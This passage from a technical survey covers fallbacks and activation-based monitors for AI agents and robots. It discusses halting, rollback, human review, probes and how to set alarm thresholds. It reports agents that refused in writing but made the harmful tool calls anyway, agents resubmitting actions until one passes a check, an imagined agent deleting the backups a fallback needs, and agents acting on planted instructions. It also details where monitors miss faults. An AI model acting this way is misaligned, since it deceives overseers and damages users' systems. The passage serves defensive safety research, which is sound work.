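For an agent, halting is the counterpart of braking. It is safe if no job is left half done and no other system is waiting for the agent. But an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave half the customers in the old table and half in the new one. If it stops between sending a payment and recording it, the next clerk or agent sees an invoice marked unpaid and pays it again.

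The usual remedy in databases is a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. It works only if the agent's tool keeps the transaction open. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool for the database SQLite that made each update permanent before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

A halt must also act on the agent's tools rather than its words. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models, all now old, to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four refused in writing but made tool calls anyway.

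Refusing one action is milder, since the agent carries on with the rest of its task. This is safe when the action can be skipped without harm, as with most deletions, but not when the action is needed to complete or undo an earlier one. For example, if an agent switches off a firewall for a test and a false alarm then blocks it from switching the firewall back on, the network is left open.

Refusal also invites another attempt. Wan and colleagues work out what this does to the error rate. Suppose a check wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability α, and the agent submits k different unsafe actions until one gets through. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

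1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 5%, that probability is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen without bad intent, because agents normally try again after a rejection. The probability doesn't increase if the check gives the same result for every variant, but an operator can't count on that. One sensible precaution is a retry budget, as *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes. When the budget runs out, the agent may only escalate to a person, wait in a safe state or stop.

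### Rolling back

In 1987, database researchers described the Saga pattern for undoing long jobs. Each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, and if the job fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea into recent agent systems, including STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of everything done so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out a weakness in another such system, Planarian, which relies on compensating actions existing and succeeding.

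Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A deleted message fails the last condition if anyone has read it.

Even a perfect restoration can do harm if other people have kept working. In tests where an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge kept that work, but when both edits touched the same line, someone had to decide between them. The result was worse with the version-control program Git, where running the standard undo command after a colleague had added a commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

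Rewinding the agent can also make it repeat its actions. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. If an operator restores an agent to a point before it made a payment, the payment is not undone and the agent may make it again. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability in such systems, and reversing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

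### Asking a person or running a script

Asking a person to decide halts the agent until they answer, so it is a safe fallback only when waiting is safe. Zabolotnii counts human review as available only if a qualified reviewer can respond before the deadline. If nobody responds in time, the agent must wait in a safe state or stop, and silence never counts as approval. An approval also lapses if the proposed action or the evidence behind it changes before the agent acts.

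*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks under a policy of asking the reviewer before risky actions, which would have led to 1,904 questions. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question.

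A scripted procedure comes closest to a Simplex fallback. It might put a website into read-only mode, finish a transfer in a fixed order or restore last night's backup. Zheng and colleagues stress that the fallback need not do the same job as the untrusted controller, since it trades capability for behaviour that engineers can analyse. The script can therefore be short enough to test from every state the agent might leave behind. *Soteria* (2026) takes a related approach, verifying a plan before execution and using it to guide recovery.

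The agent may destroy what the fallback script depends on. In an example imagined by He and Yu, an agent has to free space on a nearly full disk. It finds a folder of active backups, takes "active" to mean still in progress, and deletes the only usable restore points. The website still works, but a script that restores the last backup now has nothing to restore. The system has therefore left the safe set, just as the drone does when it flies over the road with no landing plan. Engineers should put anything the fallback needs beyond the agent's reach.

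A learned fallback needs even more caution. *From Refusal to Recovery* trains a guardrail to recover from dangerous situations as well as to refuse. In the paper's simulated driving tests, the guardrail overestimated how well its own fallback could recover.

### A database migration, step by step

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's customer addresses from an old database table to a new one. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: R0 has no effect, R1 is restorable, R2 is compensable at a known cost, R3 is hard to recover from and R4 is irreversible. Applied to the migration, they give roughly this:

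| Step | Class | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the old table | R0 | Halt |
| 2. Edit a settings file that the website does not use yet | R1 | Halt and restore the file |
| 3. Create the new table and copy the addresses | R2 | Halt and delete the new table |
| 4. Switch the website to the new table | R2 | Script completes or reverses the switch |
| *Check: compare the tables and ask a person* | | Do not continue |
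| 5. Delete the old table, with no other copy | R4 | Too late |

Halting partway through step 4 is unsafe. If the website runs on ten servers and the agent halts after switching five, some customers' changes go to the old table and some to the new one. The agent can stop safely only when all the servers use the same table, so before it starts the switch, a script must be ready to put them all on one table without the agent's help. Going back to the old table gets harder with time, because every address that a customer changes in the new table has to be copied to the old one.

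The check belongs before step 5 because responding to an alarm after the deletion can't restore the old table. An ordinary program can confirm that every address has arrived. Any activation alarm earlier in the run should also block the deletion, even if the score has since fallen. A saved copy would lower step 5 to R1, if the software confirms the copy exists before allowing the deletion. *Parallax* (2026) makes it a general rule to save the state before any destructive action and to get human approval for irreversible effects on outside systems. If the agent also had to email the customers, that step would need its own check because a backup could not recall the messages.

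The alarm score doesn't show which step the agent is on, so the software around the agent has to track the step and choose the response. It also isn't always obvious which class a step belongs to. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools using AI suggestions, his ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75 of them.

### Agent designs that borrow from Simplex

Several 2026 proposals apply the Simplex separation to agents, though most focus more on the monitor than on the fallback. Yu and colleagues place a supervision layer between the model and its tools, with a forced abort as the fallback. They tested it only by replaying logs. The layer flagged the unsafe call in time in every run where a model had refused and then acted. However, they reused detection code written to score the experiment, which covered only four tasks. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

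In He and Yu's design, a panel of language models votes on each change to a cloud system, and a rejected change doesn't run. On held-out synthetic scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. The design ensures that no change goes ahead without the required votes, but it doesn't guarantee that the votes are right. He and Yu write that assurance on this point "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent". They also want people to have an emergency override in case the panel is unavailable when someone has to act.

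Zabolotnii names the Simplex family among the closest technical predecessors of his scheme, which he calls a formal policy, "not an implemented safety guarantee". The scheme consists of mandatory checks, and a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. When a model from a different vendor wrote new test cases, the checks missed 35 of 79 deliberate faults, because no rule for combining checks can catch a fault that none of them detects.

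*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. It treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions, and records whether each recommendation is reversible and has a fallback. The framework scores proposed actions and doesn't switch control of a plant. The paper cites Black-Box Simplex as a precedent but states that the framework "does not inherit the formal safety guarantees" of verified runtime assurance.

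*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fallback more attention, with options that include restricting the plan, handing control to a human and stopping safely. But its guarantees are probabilities that engineers must estimate again whenever the language model changes. Classical Simplex was attractive partly because it avoided that work. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime assurance" for a system that responds to an alarm by giving the agent a hint to replan. This raised task success by 24.1% on average, but the agent stays in control, so there is no fallback in the Simplex sense.

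The validated physics solvers in *GURU* are the most classical fallback of the group. *GURU* says that its applications are not equally mature as certification demonstrations and that parts of the reactor-control work are still research targets. It accepts a learned model's confidence as useful evidence but not as an independent check, because that confidence shares the model's blind spots. An activation monitor is not an independent check for the same reason.

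## Choosing what the activation monitor detects and how it is built

A designer has to decide what an activation monitor should detect before deciding how to build it. Most published monitors have one of four targets:

- an unfamiliar input, unlike anything in the network's training data;
- a wrong output, such as a grey lorry that the network labels as sky;
- a future failure of the task, such as a cup that the robot is going to drop;
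- a harmful intention or request, such as an agent's plan to leak data or a user's question about making a weapon.

The targets need different data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only examples of normal operation, which helps explain why so many monitors do this. Detecting wrong outputs requires the correct outputs, and predicting task failures requires records of failed runs. Nobody can label an intention directly, so researchers label something close to it, such as the wording of a request or what the agent did next. Gao treats the target as part of any claim about a monitor. Showing that a probe detects dangerous-sounding requests doesn't show that it can detect dangerous plans.

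None of the four targets matches the Simplex switching condition. A robot can miss a cup and stop safely with an empty gripper, or deliver the cup but knock over a lamp on the way, so task success doesn't show whether the robot acted safely. A label for whether the fallback could still have recovered would be a closer match. Engineers could produce such labels by simulating the fallback from each recorded state, much as Phan and colleagues did to retrain their rover's network. But anyone with a simulator good enough to do this could probably build a classical monitor as well.

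### Why unfamiliar inputs are a poor stand-in for errors

Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs in the hope of catching wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this confuses two different sets. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the network is right on the set

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

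A perfect error monitor raises an alarm exactly when x is outside D, whereas a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs raises one when x comes from a different source than the training data, regardless of what the network does with x.

It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Someone would have to decide at which step the photographs became unfamiliar, and the network still got most of them right at the first step.

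Suppose a network is 95% accurate on 1,000 familiar images and 50% accurate on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It makes 50 errors on the familiar images and 500 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the 50 errors on familiar ones, which are 9% of all errors, and would also reject 500 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with real networks. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs and simulated a perfect detector by giving it the true labels. The detector did best on images of objects that the network had no category for, since the network can't be right about those. Even on these images, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more on images that the team had blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network, and it also rejected many correct answers.

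For robots, the mismatch is even larger. According to *SAFE*, general-purpose robot models succeed on 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded.

### Stored on/off patterns

The simplest activation monitors remember what the network's activations looked like in training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, introduced one that keeps only whether each neuron was on or off. It works on layers that replace negative values with zero, so a neuron counts as on if its value is above zero. The designer builds the monitor as follows:

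1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the on/off pattern of a layer near the output.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. This count of differences is called the Hamming distance.

At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern is not in the set for the class the network has just predicted.

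In a layer with four neurons, the training images of cars might produce two patterns, 1100 and 1110. A scooter that the network calls a car then produces the activations 2.1, 0, 0.3 and 1.4. Its pattern is 1011, which differs from 1110 in two places and from 1100 in three. With γ = 0 or γ = 1 the monitor raises an alarm, but with γ = 2 it accepts the scooter as a car. The choice of γ matters a great deal because the monitor accepts 2 of the 16 possible patterns with γ = 0, 8 with γ = 1 and 14 with γ = 2.

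Cheng and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits using a network that misread 1.19% of them. The last column below follows from that error rate and the other two columns.

| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

The paper emphasises that alarms become more trustworthy as γ grows. For a safety switch, the missed errors in the last column are more worrying. At γ = 2, the monitor misses about five errors in six. In a second test, on stop signs, more than half of the alarms at γ = 3 were real errors. However, the published percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 240 images and, if that was the sample size, this result comes from 6 errors in 11 alarms.

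### Boxes around the training activations

An on/off pattern discards how strongly each neuron fired. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which together define a box. In the paper's example, four training images of one class give a two-neuron layer the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns this class to a new image with activations (0.45, 0.40), the monitor raises an alarm because the second value is below 0.45.

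A box can include corners that contain no training data. The point (0.31, 0.51) would pass, although no training image combined a low first value with a high second one. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting the activations of each class into clusters and drawing a separate box around each.

Tighter shapes would leave less empty space, but they take more computation. The team tried octagons, which also limit how each pair of neurons can vary together. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar images than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Balls did badly because they allow every neuron the same range, although some neurons vary much more than others. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered other flexible shapes and also chose boxes, because a monitor has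 to build, store and check its regions with little time and memory. On/off patterns can also take a lot of memory. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build a pattern monitor for a layer of 84 neurons, their laptop ran out.

Both kinds of monitor work better if the designer builds them without the training images that the network misclassified. Guérin and colleagues found that one network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. Across their 54 tests, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were real.

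### Distance scores

Patterns and boxes give a yes or no, whereas a distance score measures how far the current activations are from normal ones. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Dividing by the usual variation matters because a change of 1 is alarming in a neuron that normally moves by 0.1, but not in one that normally moves by 5. Another choice is the average distance to the k most similar training cases, called the nearest neighbours.

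If there are examples of failure as well as success, the monitor can compare them. *SAFE* tests scores of the form

s = d(z, successes) − d(z, failures).

If the current activations are 5 units from the nearest successes and 2 from the nearest failures, the score is 5 − 2 = 3, which suggests trouble.

It is hard to know in advance which score will work. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) collects 19 monitors for unfamiliar inputs and compares nearly all of them on a network that classifies handwritten digits. GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, was the best at detecting added noise, with an AUROC of 0.89. On images with inverted colours its AUROC was 0, meaning it scored the inverted images as more normal than the unaltered ones. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66 on noise and a perfect 1 on inverted colours. A designer who knows which disturbances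 to expect can choose a score that detects them, but a safety monitor must also work on disturbances that nobody expected.

### Rules mined from neuron values

Instead of storing what is normal, a designer can search for conditions on the neurons that go with a particular outcome. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, do this with a decision tree, an algorithm that splits the data repeatedly by questions such as "is neuron 12 above 0.4?". Each path through the tree that ends in a group with a single outcome becomes a rule. In symbols, if σ is the list of conditions, F_l(x) the activations of layer l and P the outcome, the rule reads

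σ(F_l(x)) ⟹ P(F(x)) for every input x.

The idea goes back to *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which used only on/off conditions. At runtime, the tool uses its rules to label each output as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

For simple networks, the rules can work very well. One rule for the digit 5, with twelve conditions, covered 78% of the relevant test images and was right every time. Results were much worse for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from a layer with 263,168 activations per image, using 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified. One rule predicted an error whenever three particular neurons met their conditions. It was right every time on the training images but only 36% of the time on new ones, and it found just 8% of the errors. With so many neurons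 and so few images, some combination will fit the training data by chance.

### Linear probes

A linear probe also learns from labelled examples, but it scores each case with a weighted sum of the activations instead of testing them one at a time. Training usually adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores fit the labels. A cruder method, easy to do by hand, subtracts the average activations of the safe cases from those of the unsafe cases and uses the result as the weights.

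Suppose a layer has two neurons. Three safe cases have activations (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), with an average of (1, 3). Three unsafe cases have (2, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2), with an average of (3, 1). The difference is (2, −2), so the score is

φ(z) = 2z₁ − 2z₂.

No constant is needed, because the point halfway between the averages, (2, 2), scores 0. All three safe cases score −4, while the unsafe ones score 4, 6 and 2. Neither neuron separates the groups alone, since each group contains a case where the first neuron is at 2 and a case where the second neuron is at 2. A new case at (3, 2.5) scores 1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.73, which is a true probability only if someone has calibrated it.

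Activations of (10, 12) are far from every case in the example, and a box around the safe cases would reject them. But the probe gives them −4, the same score as the safe cases, because a linear probe measures position along only one direction. A designer might therefore run a box or distance monitor beside it to warn when activations are unlike those the probe was trained on.

### Probes that pool over many tokens

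A language model produces a new list of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A monitor has to turn all of these into one score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of doing this. Suppose a linear probe gives the four tokens of a short request the scores 0, 0, 4 and 0:

| Method | Combined score |
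|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1 |
| Highest token | 4 |
| Last token | 0 |
| Highest mean over a sliding window (here two tokens) | 2 |
| Softmax, which gives higher scores more weight | 1.7 |

The softmax method weights each token by e^(s/5), where s is the token's score and 5 is the setting McKenzie and colleagues used. The sixth method, an attention probe, learns two sets of weights, one for how much each token counts and one for what it contributes. If the attention probe gave the third token in this example 70% of the weight, the combined score would be 2.8.

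Taking the maximum catches a single dangerous word in a long text but also reacts to a single misleading one. Probes that used only the last token consistently did badly. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the meaning of a request often depends on all of its words.

### Detecting high-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained these probes to detect high-stakes interactions, such as conversations about medical treatment, in which the language model's response could have serious consequences. Stakes are a property of the situation, so a request can be high-stakes even if the user means well and the model answers perfectly. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the interaction more closely and does not indicate a fault.

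The team read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers, at layer 31. They trained the probes on requests written by another model, GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations with tool-using assistants. The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models that the team had prompted or trained for the same job. An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a language model with 8 billion parameters. This comparison assumes that the monitored model is running anyway.

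At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They recommend filtering cases with a probe, which uses little compute, and passing the uncertain ones to a monitor that uses more.

The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, although people who checked its labels mostly agreed with them. The team removed ambiguous cases and made half of each dataset high-stakes, whereas high-stakes cases are rare in most real systems.

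Hand-written examples show that wording could mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It could also miss high-stakes requests that used ethical language, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering". Adding even 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its results, and with more examples it beat the best prompted language model. This suggests that a probe trained elsewhere needs examples from its new setting before anyone relies on it.

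### Readable monitors built from logic gates

People can't tell from a probe's weights why it raised an alarm. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds monitors that a person can read. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as a free offer or a personal address.

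For each feature, the method records whether it was active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. It then ranks these yes/no values by

r = |Pr(b = 1 | y = 1) − Pr(b = 1 | y = 0)|,

where b is the value and y is the label. A feature active in 70% of spam messages and 10% of others gets r = 0.6. The method keeps the highest-ranked values and builds small circuits from them, using AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. It can do this by simplifying a trained classifier, searching through formulas or training the gates directly.

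On 24 classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B, circuits found by search averaged 80.5% accuracy, using about four features and four gates each. A conventional classifier with access to all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best probes on raw activations reached 83.8%. But the circuits could read every layer and token, while the other monitors read only the last token at layer 20. With the same restriction, the circuits' accuracy fell to 74.0%. More flexible classifiers did no better than the circuits when Spanioli and David gave them the same selected features. For these tasks, accuracy depended more on which layers and tokens the monitor read than on how it combined the features.

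The circuits beat the conventional feature classifier by an average of 2.6 percentage points when the answer depended on which ideas appeared in a text, as in spam detection, but trailed it by 5.6 points when the answer depended on how two statements related to each other. Many agent faults look more like the second type. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the user asked for it but serious if the user said to keep it. Spanioli and David tested the circuits only on fixed datasets, not on agents at work, and reported accuracy rather than detection at a low false-alarm rate.

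### Predicting robot failures

*SAFE* has a target closer to what a safety switch needs, namely whether the robot will fail its task. Its developers recorded successful and failed runs of several vision-language-action models and labelled each run only by how it ended. They took the activations of the last layer at each step and trained two small networks on them. One, a multilayer perceptron, scores each step separately and adds the scores up:

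s_t = Σ σ(g(z_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to t,

where g is the small network and σ the sigmoid. The total can only rise, so even a successful run builds up a score, and the alarm threshold has to change with time. The other, called an LSTM, carries a memory from step to step and gives a single score between 0 and 1.

One of the simulators ended a run as soon as the robot succeeded but let failed runs continue to the time limit, so a monitor could have looked perfect just by counting steps. The team therefore compared all runs of a task at the same length.

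In simulation, the multilayer perceptron reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it was not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance score. Activations from failing runs of different tasks often clustered together, which would explain why the monitor worked on new tasks. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the activations were less clearly separated, and no method exceeded a weak AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks.

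The monitor added less than a millisecond per step, but a fast calculation doesn't guarantee an early alarm. In simulation, some alarms may have come before the failure. In the two failed real-robot runs the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm that late can stop a pointless attempt, but it can't keep a fragile object from being dropped.

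### The limit on what activations can reveal

Gao's proof that activations hold nothing the network's input lacks takes only a few lines. Let O be everything that the network has received so far, A its activations and Y the outcome that the monitor should predict. The activations are a fixed function of the input, so A = f(O). Any alarm rule h(A) is therefore the same as h(f(O)), which is a rule about the input. The best possible rule based on the input must be at least as good as the best rule based on the activations. In the notation of information theory,

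I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The proof compares the probe with an observer of unlimited ability, who could rerun the whole network and analyse the result, but real monitors have limited time and data. For example, suppose the input is a list of a thousand zeros and ones, and the outcome depends on whether the number of ones is odd. A small classifier would struggle to learn this rule from the list. But if the network has already computed the answer and represents it in one neuron, a probe can read it immediately.

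The observer must also receive all of the network's input. If a text monitor receives only the user's latest message, but the agent has also read a hidden instruction in a web page, the activations may well contain information that the monitor lacks. A better probe might fix this, but so might giving the text monitor the web page.

In practice, then, the reasons to use activations are how little computation the monitor needs and when it can detect a problem. The small networks in *SAFE*, for example, took less than a minute to train. To test whether a probe outperforms an ordinary monitor, experiments must give both the same information at the same moment. Activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two of Gao's four test settings. A high score shows that the activations resemble those from cases that someone labelled as harmful, which is not direct evidence of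 a hidden intention.

### What "verified" can mean

Engineers can verify that a monitor's code calculates what its designer intended. This is easy for most activation monitors, because a box needs only comparisons and a linear probe needs only multiplication and addition. Engineers can sometimes also prove a rule about the network's behaviour. But neither kind of proof establishes how well the alarm correlates with real danger, which engineers can only estimate from data.

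| Monitor | What a proof can establish | What needs data |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | The alarm means that the pattern is outside the stored set | Whether such patterns go with errors |
| Boxes | The cases used to build the boxes never raise an alarm | Whether other safe cases fall inside and errors outside |
| Distance scores | The program calculates the distance correctly | Whether greater distance means greater danger |
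| Mined rules | The network gives a certain output whenever the rule holds within a stated region | Whether that output is correct |
| Linear and pooled probes | The program calculates the score correctly | Whether high scores precede faults |
| Logic circuits | Before pruning, the circuit matches the rounded classifier it came from | Whether the features mean what their descriptions suggest and predict faults |

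The "sure guarantee" that Cheng and colleagues describe for their monitor covers only the first row. An alarm always means that the pattern is new, but the output may still be correct.

Some mined rules can be proved. Gopinath and colleagues passed the rule for the digit 5 to Marabou, a program that proves statements about neural networks. In 15 seconds, Marabou proved that the network always answers "5" when the activations and the input lie within the ranges seen in the training images that support the rule. For a rule about the digit 2, it ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers in 20 minutes. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* warns that such proofs may not be feasible for large networks.

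Even the successful proof does not show that the image is a 5. Proving that would require a mathematical definition of every image that counts as a 5, and anyone who had one would have little need for a neural network. The rover's monitor does not have this problem, because the formula for stopping distance relates its measurements directly to a collision.

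## Setting the alarm threshold within a false-alarm budget

Operators usually choose an activation monitor's alarm threshold by setting a false-alarm budget, the largest share of safe cases they are willing to interrupt, and finding the threshold that catches the most faults within it. They first have to choose the decision unit, which is what counts as one case. A monitor may check an agent before each of twenty actions, but a false alarm at any one of them stops the user's whole task. It therefore usually makes sense to count alarms per task, or per run for a robot.

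### False alarms add up over a task

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of checks and a task involves ten of them. If the checks are independent, the share of safe tasks that raise at least one alarm follows the same formula as for an agent that keeps resubmitting unsafe actions. With a false-alarm rate p per check and n checks, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao gives these values for p = 5%:

| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
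|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks that raise an alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm during a 20-check task to 5%, the operator needs a false-alarm rate per check of p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20), which is about 0.26%, or one false alarm in 390 checks. A robot that runs for a minute with ten checks a second has 600 checks, so the allowed rate per check falls below 0.01%.

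Checks within a task are rarely independent, because the activations at one step tend to resemble those at the next. One odd but safe task might set off several alarms while the others set off none. Gao shows that without independence, n checks that each have a false-alarm rate of p can produce a rate per task anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. More data on single checks can't narrow this range, so the operator has to measure false alarms over whole tasks.

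*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, exceeded its false-alarm target when its developers first calibrated it on separate windows of each machine's history. The target was 5%, but on machines that ran until they failed, it flagged an average of 9.8% of the windows it should have let through. When they calibrated it on whole histories instead, it stayed under 5% on both of their datasets.

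### Calibrating on each task's highest score

A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the highest score is all that the operator needs to keep. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside calibration data, meaning labelled tasks that play no part in training the monitor.
2. For each safe task, record the highest score at any check.
3. Choose a threshold that few enough of these highest scores exceed.

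If a safe task scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 at its four checks, the calibration uses only the highest score, 0.6. It no longer matters how strongly the checks depend on each other, because the highest score already reflects that.

Robot monitors often need a threshold that changes during the run, since a score like the running total in *SAFE* rises even when all goes well. *Foresight* (2026) spells out the calculation. At each step t, the developers work out the average score μ_t over successful runs and its typical spread σ_t. For each successful run i, they then record

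R_i = the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t at any step,

and choose a cut-off q that only the permitted share of runs exceeds. The alarm sounds when s_t ≥ μ_t + qσ_t. If successful runs average 10 at some step with a spread of 2, and q is 3, the threshold at that step is 16. *SAFE* uses the same kind of threshold, and so does *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which adds that the guarantee holds only if calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that nobody could tell from the statistics which runs came from which group.

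There are two kinds of guarantee on offer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare them for language models, counting a false alarm if any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. The weaker guarantee keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. If k of n safe calibration tasks would raise an alarm, the rule is to choose the most sensitive threshold for which

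(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ budget.

With a 5% budget, 19 safe tasks are enough if the threshold is set at their highest score, so that none of them raises an alarm. But an operator draws only one calibration set, and there is a 38% chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5%. The stronger guarantee limits that chance, typically to 5%, but needs more data.

Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold on a separate checking model's score with more elaborate sequential tests. They used solutions to maths problems and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The single threshold stayed within its false-alarm budget, performed competitively, and raised alarms earlier, after about half the steps of a wrong solution. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of statistical method. When the team replaced the checking model's score with the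 language model's own confidence in each token, which takes almost no extra compute, the detection rate fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%.

### Why a 5% budget needs 59 safe tasks

The minimum amount of data for the stronger guarantee follows from a short argument. Let t* be the score that exactly 5% of safe tasks exceed. The most cautious threshold that the calibration data can supply is the highest score among the m safe tasks. That threshold is too low only if every one of the m tasks scored below t*. A single safe task does so with probability 0.95, so m independent ones all do so with probability 0.95ᵐ. For a budget α and a permitted chance of error δ, the operator therefore needs

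(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the minimum is 59 safe tasks. With 58, the chance of a bad threshold would still be 5.1%. The formula is older than activation monitors: *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives it for classifiers in general. Smaller budgets quickly become expensive:

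| False-alarm budget per task | Minimum number of safe tasks, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tasks must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten tasks. Meeting the minimum also does not show how many faults the monitor will catch. If the single highest score sets the threshold, one unusual task can make it too high. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, reports this problem with a looser method. With only 20 successful runs for calibration, a single outlier could raise the threshold so far that some monitors missed many failures. More data reduces this risk, because with 93 safe tasks the operator can use the second-highest score at the same budget and confidence.

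### Four activation monitors at fixed thresholds

Gao applied the 95%-confidence method in four settings. Each monitor had to predict something different:

- whether a request was high-stakes, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues;
- whether the language model Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it had written anything;
- whether an AgentDojo agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read;
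- whether a browser agent would fail a task in a customer-management program, before each of its actions. This test used ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web agents.

Gao set every threshold from the calibration data alone. For the two agent settings, Gao also fixed the whole procedure before seeing any test results, but already knew earlier results on the first two benchmarks. In the table, "safe" means that what the monitor was meant to detect was absent, and each pair of percentages gives the false-alarm rate followed by the share of real cases detected.

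| Activation monitor | Safe calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
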